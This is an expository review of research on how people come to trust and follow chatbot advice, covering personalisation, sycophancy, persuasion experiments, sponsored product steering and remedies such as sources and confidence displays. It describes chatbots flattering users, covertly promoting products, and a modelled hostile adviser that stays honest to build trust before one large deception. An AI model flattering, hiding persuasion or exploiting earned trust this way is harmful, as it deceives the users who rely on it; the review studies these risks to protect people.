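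Participants also rated how willing they were to accept and act on the chatbot's advice. After the first day, these ratings were a little over a third of a standard deviation lower in both personalised groups. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. This can't explain the result for the chatbot with a memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same personalisation instructions as the chatbot with the survey profile, and these may have made its advice less appealing.

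Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. These increases were mostly similar across the three groups. Willingness rose fastest among people whose chatbot had the survey profile, but they had started out less willing and were catching up. No group answered the daily questions without talking to a chatbot, so some of the increases may come from answering the same questions every day. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten people who dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

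Other studies of personalisation have had mixed results, partly because some did not include a non-personalised version for comparison. According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues identified personalisation as the most effective strategy in three experiments on political persuasion. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment, which included a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and found no significant difference.

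### Flattery and being told one is right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied chatbots that approve of what a user has done. They gave 11 language models posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault 51 per cent of the time.

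The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a response that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the response or chatbot was flattering.

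| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants could repair the relationship by, for example, apologising or changing their own behaviour. They also rated the flattering responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more inclined to use it again. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, which has three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, Cheng and colleagues report that even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

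These are good experiments on how flattery affects people's view of a quarrel, though they measured whether people intended to apologise rather than whether they did. They are weaker evidence that flattery increases compliance, because the two chatbots gave different advice. One told people they had behaved well, while the second was more likely to raise the other person's point of view. People may simply have believed whichever chatbot they talked to. In a cleaner test, both chatbots would tell the user to apologise, but only one would praise the user's honesty and good sense.

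The evidence that flattery makes people more likely to follow the same advice is so far correlational. Luettgau and colleagues found that people more often followed advice from conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them. They found no such link for sycophancy overall, and they decided to analyse flattery separately only after seeing the data. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was associated with successful persuasion, but neither study assigned flattery at random.

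The higher trust ratings are hard to explain on the learning view, since people trusted the chatbot more when it contradicted the forum's verdict. But they had no feedback, and may have treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did. Someone who is sure they were right to walk out of a wedding will think a chatbot that agrees has better judgement.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

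Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that whether people follow a chatbot's advice can depend on how it presents that advice. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

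In one experiment, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw sensible-sounding advice from the chatbot on a dilemma.

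People who had seen the useless advice trusted AdviceAI much less and said they were less willing to follow it, but they changed their answers about as much. Selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers apart by about 24 points when AdviceAI had been helpful and 29 points when it had been useless, a difference well within the margin of error. People who got no feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments may not have known that the chatbot was unreliable, but people here did know, and this made no detectable difference to how much its next piece of advice changed their answers.

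In the next experiment, AdviceAI was always helpful beforehand and always recommended the selfish option, and the researchers varied its reasons. The 663 participants read one of three versions:

- sensible reasons, such as the uses they could find for an extra $100
- no reasons, only a recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma
- absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell too cheaply.

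A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and go along with it if it seems good enough.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also found that giving reasons for the advice made no difference to its influence on moral judgments, whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or a human adviser. They suggest that advice of any kind offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports 1,269 participants.

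People may still respond to good reasons. The version without reasons already mentioned both prices, and anyone can see why a person might prefer $300 to $200. Reasons might matter more if they told people something new, such as that the uncle needed the laptop for a job interview.

People's responses to AdviceAI's absurd reasons, which mentioned sentient laptops, squirrels and aliens, show that they read an AI system's advice and do not follow whatever it says. Landes and colleagues did not predict that these reasons would backfire, so the size of that effect needs confirming. Obvious nonsense is also easy to reject, whereas a real chatbot's bad advice usually sounds reasonable, like the advice to run several antivirus programs that many of Lit and colleagues' participants accepted. A person who checks only whether advice seems good enough will accept plausible mistakes of this kind.

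### Liking, returning and complying

There is strong evidence that people like a chatbot more when it flatters them. Cheng and colleagues assigned flattery at random and found that it raised ratings for both imagined and real disputes. The effect of warmth, however, may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which people had 20 sessions with chatbots that sought a relationship with them to different degrees. The more relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations, but this benefit shrank with repetition, and the chatbots did not improve people's emotional or social health.

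Researchers know less about whether people return to an adviser. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors and others who give advice in their work compared the most popular replies on a self-discipline forum with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which were which. They rated the models' replies as warmer and more likely to be effective, and were more willing to seek advice from the same source again. But the replies differed in content as well as warmth, and the raters were judging advice written for someone else. Cheng and colleagues' participants also only said they would return. In the trials that lasted several days, researchers paid people to come back, so their attendance is not evidence that they wanted to.

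Regular use may change whom people want to ask for advice. After five days, participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend or an expert. Two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking other people. The exception was the group whose chatbot had the survey profile, so personalisation did not cause the shift.

The evidence that an adviser's manner increases compliance is the weakest of the three. Warmth did not detectably change decisions about the flood barrier. Personalisation raised self-reported compliance by four percentage points in one trial but did not increase acceptance of impossible suggestions in another. Nobody has isolated the effect of flattery. Ratings of willingness to follow advice can't substitute for measures of compliance, because Landes and colleagues' participants said they were less willing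 to follow the useless version of AdviceAI but moved just as far towards its recommendation.

Liking a chatbot might still make people more persuadable in narrower circumstances, such as when it corrects its own mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or a second chatbot posing as an expert later corrected the claim. All three corrections worked equally well on average. People who liked Drew more changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction. This fits the leader view, but Drew was friendly to everyone, so the study did not test whether friendliness caused the effect. People who warm to a chatbot may be more open to persuasion anyway.

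Flattery could increase how much advice people follow by bringing them back more often, even if it doesn't make them more likely to follow any given piece of advice. Suppose someone consults a blunt chatbot ten times a month and follows its advice 60 per cent of the time. If they would consult a flattering one 15 times and follow its advice at the same rate, they would act on nine recommendations instead of six. An experiment that measured compliance within one conversation would show no difference between the two chatbots.

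## How an adviser can exploit trust to mislead people

A dishonest adviser can earn people's trust over repeated use, then exploit it to get them to accept one very bad recommendation. For example, a financial adviser might give a client sound advice on small savings for years before steering them into a worthless pension. An adviser can also gain unearned trust, for example by writing a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. These two methods call for different precautions. Checking past advice would not protect the financial adviser's client, because all of it was good, and someone reading a convincing explanation from an unfamiliar adviser has no past advice to check.

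### Honest advice as an investment

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person who has to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The person can judge the other party only by their actions, so the other party becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A friend would do this anyway, but an enemy also has a reason to, because people who believe the enemy today will still be listening when the enemy has more to gain from a lie. Sobel also describes when it is advantageous to stop building a reputation and "cash in" on it.

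In an invented example, a user faces five decisions, each with two options, and without advice would choose correctly half the time. The first four decisions have a stake of 1 point each, and the fifth has a stake of 10. The user wins the stake by choosing correctly, loses it by choosing wrongly, and learns the result after each decision.

The adviser always knows the right answer. With probability 0.6 it shares the user's interests and tells the truth. Otherwise it is hostile, gaining the stake when the user is wrong and losing it when the user is right. The user follows the adviser until it misleads them and ignores it from then on. Once ignored, a hostile adviser breaks even on average because the user is guessing.

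The table shows what a hostile adviser can expect to earn, depending on when it first misleads the user.

| First misleads the user on | Lost by honest advice | Gained by misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decision 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Decision 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Decision 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Never | 14 | 0 | −14 |

The hostile adviser does best by answering honestly on the first four decisions and misleading the user on the fifth. It loses 4 points by being honest but gains more than that by misleading the user.

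A user who understands this learns nothing about the adviser's motives from the first four decisions, since a friendly adviser and a hostile one would both have told the truth:

probability that the adviser is friendly = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

If hostile advisers instead lied at random half the time, only one in 16 would get through four decisions without lying, and the probability that an adviser with a clean record was friendly would rise to 0.96. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against a hostile adviser that lies at random, but no evidence against one that builds trust before it lies.

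A user who only counts successes will be too confident. Under the updating rule described earlier, after four correct answers a user who starts at Beta(3, 2) will estimate the chance that the fifth is right at 7/9, or about 0.78. The true chance is still 0.6. The user has mistaken good evidence of what Mayer and colleagues call ability for evidence of integrity. The four answers show that the adviser knows the subject, but they show little about how it will use that knowledge when it has more to gain.

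Even a user who understands the plan should take the fifth piece of advice if the only alternative is to guess, because the advice has a 60 per cent chance of being right, compared with 50 per cent for a guess. Over all five decisions, following the adviser earns the user 6 points on average, compared with zero for guessing. People can therefore sensibly consult an adviser that has a 40 per cent chance of being hostile, although some who do will lose badly.

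The mistake matters more when the user can check the advice. Suppose the user can give up 6 points for a second opinion on the fifth decision, which always reveals the right answer and so leaves the user with 4 points. A user who knows that the advice is right 60 per cent of the time expects only 2 points from following it, and so chooses the second opinion. The user who counted successes expects about 5.6 points from following the advice, and so turns the second opinion down.

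### Protection against a patient adviser

People often test a stranger with small tasks before trusting them with large ones. This limits early losses and exposes incompetent or greedy advisers, but not a hostile adviser who is willing to wait. In the example, a hostile adviser who waits gives up 4 points by being honest, and also the 1 point it could have gained by misleading the user at the start. It therefore does better by waiting only if the last stake is greater than 5 points. If the last stake is below 5, it does better to mislead the user at once, and the user then loses 1 point and learns that the adviser is hostile.

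Users can therefore protect themselves by not letting much more depend on one recommendation than on the ones before it. Someone who wants to invest £10,000 on a chatbot's advice could split the money into several decisions, as long as they learn how each one turned out before making the next. It also helps if the adviser expects the user to check every large decision. A hostile adviser would then gain nothing by building trust first, and would do best to mislead the user on the first small decision.

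The hostile adviser has a reason to be honest on the four small decisions only because the user later finds out which answers were right. Without that feedback, it can mislead the user on all five decisions and earn 14 points instead of 6. Feedback therefore protects the user on the small decisions, but it arrives too late to help with the large one.

Sobel also uses his theory to explain why people can rely on long-term arrangements without binding contracts. A selfish adviser will stay honest as long as its future business is worth more than what it would gain by lying. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of subscribers has a lot of future business to lose. But it loses that business only if users notice that the chatbot misled them, and with most kinds of advice they may not.

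A chatbot also differs from the adviser in the example in that the people who control it can change. Its owner may start taking commissions, or another company may put it on a website with new instructions. Even if the chatbot's earlier advice was honest and nobody planned to exploit the trust it earned, the new controller would inherit that trust. The user's estimate of 0.6 would then be out of date, since it describes whoever controlled the chatbot before.

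Later theorists have found much the same sequence. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise models in which an adviser or firm typically builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. Their own model concerns a known adversary, a spy who holds secret information about a target. The spy avoids acting on the information for a while to seem ignorant, and the target becomes less careful. The target trusts that the spy is ignorant, rather than well-meaning, but the spy benefits from waiting for the same reason an adviser does.

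### Whether people see it coming

In the five-decision example, the hostile adviser is a perfect strategist and the user is either perfectly rational or naive. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested how real people behave in a similar situation. Senders gave receivers true or false messages over several periods. One of these, the key period, counted five or ten times as much as the others. Only 10 or 20 per cent of the senders were benevolent, depending on the version of the experiment.

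Malevolent senders told the truth up to the key period and then lied roughly a quarter of the time. This tactic earned more on average than the other strategies observed. It worked because most receivers were not especially cautious in the key period if the sender had not lied to them before.

The results didn't match standard game theory, which assumes that everyone reasons about everyone else's plans. A model in which three quarters of the participants reason coarsely fitted better. Roughly speaking, these participants have an idea of how often hostile senders lie overall, but don't consider when such a sender would choose to lie. They therefore treat a run of true messages as if hostile senders lied at random, and arrive at something like the 0.96 in the example when the right answer is closer to 0.6.

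The experiment is good evidence that people can fail to anticipate this kind of deception even when the rules of the game make it fairly obvious. People who receive advice in everyday life have less warning, because nobody tells them which decision is the key one or what share of advisers are hostile. But they usually have more to lose than participants in an experiment, and they can ask someone else. The experiment also used human senders rather than automated advisers. In the closest chatbot study, by Jones and colleagues, nearly all participants accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot with a perfect record, though that question didn't carry higher stakes than the others.

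A program can learn by trial and error how to shape people's choices, without anyone explaining a strategy to it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network to imitate how people had played a simple game, trained a second program to steer the imitation, and then tested the second program on real people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options while the program decided when each would pay a reward. It had to make rewards available equally often on both, yet people chose the option it was steering them towards about 70 per cent of the time.

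Another of their games measured trust more directly. In each round, an investor decided how much money to hand to a trustee, the amount tripled, and the trustee decided how much to give back. The program played the trustee. One version's goal was to finish with as much money as possible, and another's was to leave both players with similar amounts. Each did well at its goal. Handing over money is a form of reliance, so the program influenced how much people relied on it solely through the amounts it returned.

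These were narrow games with fixed rules, and the program had records of many earlier players to learn from. It gave no advice and used no words. The same method could also be used for good, as in the version that evened out the players' earnings. But the experiment suggests that a program with a goal, plenty of data and a way to practise may be able to exploit trust without scheming or understanding people.

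### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An adviser without a good record can still try to make people believe a particular answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied whether a plausible explanation can maintain people's trust in a wrong answer. They gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Every question came with an AI system's answer and a few sentences of explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

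Some of the average ratings were:

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

When participants said they had based their rating on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues emphasise this worrying result, but it covers only about 65 per cent of ratings. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. People were better at telling the difference when the question was easy or when they knew something about it, which agrees with Jones and colleagues' findings about confident participants. In medicine and business, they trusted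 the wrong answers more.

The experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to trust, because nobody saw the wrong answers without them. People may have trusted right and wrong answers equally just because they couldn't tell which was which. The researchers had also removed the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness in an automated check, so the results apply to fairly good explanations rather than typical ones. Finally, participants rated their trust but didn't have to choose an answer, and earlier experiments showed that people's ratings of an adviser can be a poor guide to whether they follow it.

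People trusted explanations most when they read as if a neutral expert had written them. Flattering and emotional explanations did worse in most subjects. If this holds more widely, sounding like a neutral expert does more to keep people trusting a wrong answer than the manner that makes them enjoy a chatbot's company, and people who watch for flattery as a sign of manipulation will miss the more effective kind.

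Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong barely affected the next rating, changing it by about 0.01 points, compared with 0.37 for the current answer. Over the whole session, trust fell slightly, by about 0.005 points per question. In the five-decision example, by contrast, the adviser's influence on the last question depended entirely on its conduct on the first four. An adviser that relies on convincing explanations doesn't need to build trust through honesty first. It also doesn't seem to lose much trust because of earlier lies, at least when people apparently aren't learning which answers were right.

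Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell further after participants had rated a long run of answers 3 or lower. They count such a low rating as detecting an attack, and suggest that repeated detection gradually erodes trust. It may, but a participant who distrusts everything will also give a long run of low ratings followed by another low one, without having learned anything.

Their conclusion that people with high initial trust in AI are especially vulnerable needs a similar qualification. Participants who began with strong trust in AI trusted wrong answers more than other groups did, averaging 4.61. But they rated right answers 5.78, a wider gap than in any other group. They gave high ratings overall, but still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than most.

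Fan and colleagues propose that systems defend against such explanations by checking every figure and citation against a source and marking the ones they can't confirm. They also suggest stating uncertainty more strongly on hard questions, but they haven't tested either idea. Checking citations should at least catch invented ones, though an explanation can still reach a wrong conclusion from real sources.

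### Steering people's purchases

Somebody may pay to have a shopping chatbot mislead its users. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people discussed two products with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers told the assistant to ask about the shopper's preferences and subtly promote one of the products without lying. About 36 per cent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product.

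About 39 per cent of participants didn't notice that the assistant was trying to influence them. It had a stronger effect on their choices, but it also changed the choices of participants who did notice. The purchase was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by going along with the assistant.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a more realistic version with newer models. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a real book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored". The last column of the table shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterwards, scoring people who had noticed no promotion as zero.

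| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

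People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference, but the rate nearly tripled when the chatbot argued for particular books. What the chatbot said mattered much more than where the books appeared. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also much less effective. A company that wanted to avoid detection would therefore lose some of its influence but keep a good deal, since people using the chatbot that hid its purpose still picked sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

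The labels and the warning reduced the rate by under six points, a difference that chance could explain. The true reduction might be as large as 12 points, so this result doesn't show that labels have no effect. But more than half of the people who had read that the chatbot would promote certain books still chose one of them. Sah and colleagues found something similar when human advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, and attributed it to the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face. That explanation seems less likely here, because no adviser was watching the shoppers. They may have chosen the book because it appealed to them.

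Many participants who picked a sponsored book may have made no mistake, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbot could steer people, but it doesn't show that this harmed them. Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in the search-engine group. Fewer than four in ten had wanted to keep their book before learning this, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

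A warning may work better when it appears at the moment it is needed. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom detected a chatbot's manipulative messages but complied less after a just-in-time warning. Salvi and colleagues' participants read their warning before they started shopping, and may have stopped thinking about it once the conversation became interesting. But the labels in that study stayed on the screen throughout, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

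### Whether influence needs trust

The shoppers who ignored the labels raise the wider question of whether a chatbot needs people's trust to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence, because the persuaders in its experiments were strangers with no track record. The researchers analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

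In the first three studies, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The table shows how much further human persuaders moved opinions than an unrelated chat did, and how much further AI systems moved them than human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | Extra points moved by AI |
|---|---|---|
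| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters chose the topics, studied them for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Even so, no individual human beat the AI average by more than chance would produce.

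The fourth study measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about another subject, those who talked to the canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI system gave about 21 pence more. Participants gave up real money, though the sum was small and it is easier to give away money the researchers have just provided than one's own.

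The advantage seems to come largely from how much the AI systems said. They wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed opinions more.

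That pattern compares only 13 groups, and groups that differ in their number of claims also differ in other ways. The limit is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. But it changed several things at once, and people who talked to the slower system also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Their ratings of its arguments and how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much, which suggests that information mattered more than rapport.

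Participants were persuaded about as much when claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate, and felt just as strongly that they had learned a lot. How much they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). None of the persuaders in these studies had instructions to deceive anyone, but a persuader with such instructions would apparently have met little resistance.

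A chatbot can change people's minds without a good record, a long relationship or a label that says it is a computer, but it may still need some trust. Someone who accepts a stranger's statistic about immigration is trusting the stranger a little, perhaps without thinking, not to have made it up. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure trust before the conversations, so they can't tell whether more trusting people changed their views more. The participants who went along with AdviceAI after it had recommended potted plants for a group project are better evidence of influence without trust, since they had said they distrusted it.

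Influence of this kind also fades. When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Participants in the donation study received another pound about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI system gave no detectably larger share of it than the others. A short-lived effect is enough for a deceiver who needs one signature or payment, but someone who wanted to change how people vote would need them to keep coming back to talk.

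### Trust built over months and then abused

Nobody seems to have followed people who used a real assistant for months, came to trust it, and then received misleading advice from it. The evidence for this danger comes from theory, games that last less than an hour, and single sessions with a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues came closest when they tested people with impossible suggestions after five days of conversation. But everyone in that trial had talked to a chatbot for the same five days, so it can't show whether those conversations made people easier to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers and that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust.

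A long study is hard to run, partly because researchers can't ethically give bad medical or financial advice to people who have come to depend on an adviser. A less harmful study could use book recommendations. Suppose an assistant recommends books honestly to one group for six months, while a second group starts using it the day before the test. The assistant then promotes randomly chosen books to everyone, in the same words. If the first group chose more of the promoted books, earned trust would have made the promotion more persuasive, whereas if both groups chose the same number, the arguments alone would have persuaded them.

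The researchers would have to assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use an assistant for six months probably trusted it more to begin with. They would also have to track everyone who stopped using it early and include them in the comparison. Otherwise the six-month group would contain only the people who kept using it.

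## What brings reliance back into line with accuracy

A remedy improves calibration only if people reject more of the wrong advice and still accept the right advice. Making a chatbot rude or slow is an easy way to reduce reliance on it, but this leaves people worse off if most of its advice is good.

### Losing errors without losing good advice

Suppose an adviser is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and its users follow 90 per cent of both its right and its wrong advice. In this example, a general warning would lower both rates to 70 per cent by making users more suspicious of everything. Links to good sources would expose some of the errors, so users would follow only 70 per cent of the wrong advice but still follow 90 per cent of the right advice.

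| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| General warning | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Links to sources | 72 | 14 | 78 |
| Following every recommendation | 80 | 20 | 80 |

With the warning, people accept four fewer wrong recommendations but also 16 fewer correct ones. The links prevent the same four errors without reducing how many correct recommendations people accept. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would judge the two remedies equally good.

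Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice in this example, so a remedy increases the number of correct answers only if it cuts acceptance of wrong advice by more than four times as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice. If the adviser were right only half the time, any remedy that cut acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice would help. This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. Someone who takes a dangerous drug on bad advice is harmed far more than someone who ignores a good tip about sleep, so in medicine a general warning may be justified even if it leads people to reject some good advice.

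### Feedback

The learning view implies that feedback should help. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback made people much less likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong. It helps less when an adviser is usually right, like the speed-dating model in Ahn and colleagues' two experiments, which was about 79 per cent accurate. There, feedback raised the weight participants gave to the model's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It reduced the error in participants' predictions by about half that much in one experiment, and by too little to distinguish from zero in the other.

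Part of the reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. Without feedback, people moved past the model's prediction 8 per cent of the time and away from it 3 per cent of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21 and 7 per cent. Moving slightly past the model's prediction did no harm on average, but moving far past it or away from it made predictions worse.

An adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time is wrong on one question in five, so a person who reacts to each result will keep changing their mind about it. A running score over many questions would probably be a steadier guide, though Ahn and colleagues didn't test one. People would still need information about each answer to decide which ones to reject, because even an accurate score only shows how often the adviser is right overall.

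### Displayed confidence and explanations

An adviser could provide that information by showing how confident it is or explaining its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Participants earned more for correct answers and learned after each answer whether it was right.

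Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI, and for LSAT questions it was a short argument written by a person.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either. Those who also saw explanations did no better, at 88 per cent. Explanations tended to make people agree with the AI more whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5 points better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues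 suggest that they learned from this to rely on it less.

No group saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence figures helped. But people could have used the figures to decide which answers to double-check. The AI was wrong on eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was less confident.

Useful confidence figures are harder to get from a language model. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on two LSAT questions and on the number of beans in two jars. About half the advice was bad. For one group, they highlighted in pink or red every word to which the model had given a probability below about 61 per cent. But a model can give "therefore" a low probability just because "so" would fit equally well, and still give high probabilities to the words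 of a false conclusion. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the highlighting rejected more of the wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more of the right advice, although that difference could be due to chance. On the jars, the highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice in full.

Another group saw a standing reminder to verify the chatbot's answers. On the LSAT questions, this was the only change that clearly led people to follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. It brought no such benefit on the jars. A later review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, which is an odd reading of the LSAT result, since the reminder improved behaviour there. A stronger reason to doubt the reminder's benefit is that the LSAT result comes from only two questions.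 Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

Bo and colleagues measured the balance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. In the 100-question example, this ratio is 1 with no remedy or with the general warning, and about 1.3 with the links. The ratio can mislead when reliance is very low. People who followed 10 per cent of the right advice and 5 per cent of the wrong advice would score 2, even though they rejected 72 of the 80 correct recommendations.

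### Explanations and sources from a chatbot

Explanations written by a language model seem to have much the same effect as the older kind. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Theta was wrong on half of the questions, and nobody told participants which half. The researchers varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it listed sources.

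| Theta gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. But sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people opened a source only about a quarter of the time.

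The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. Invented or badly chosen sources would not contradict them, and some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Theta once claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million.

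Theta's poor accuracy also affects how useful each remedy looks. If people behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would answer 58 per cent of questions correctly when it gave only answers, 66 per cent with explanations and 65 per cent with sources. Explanations would do as well as sources simply because they make people agree more with an adviser that is usually right. That benefit would disappear on any subject where the adviser was usually wrong, and people would have no way of noticing.

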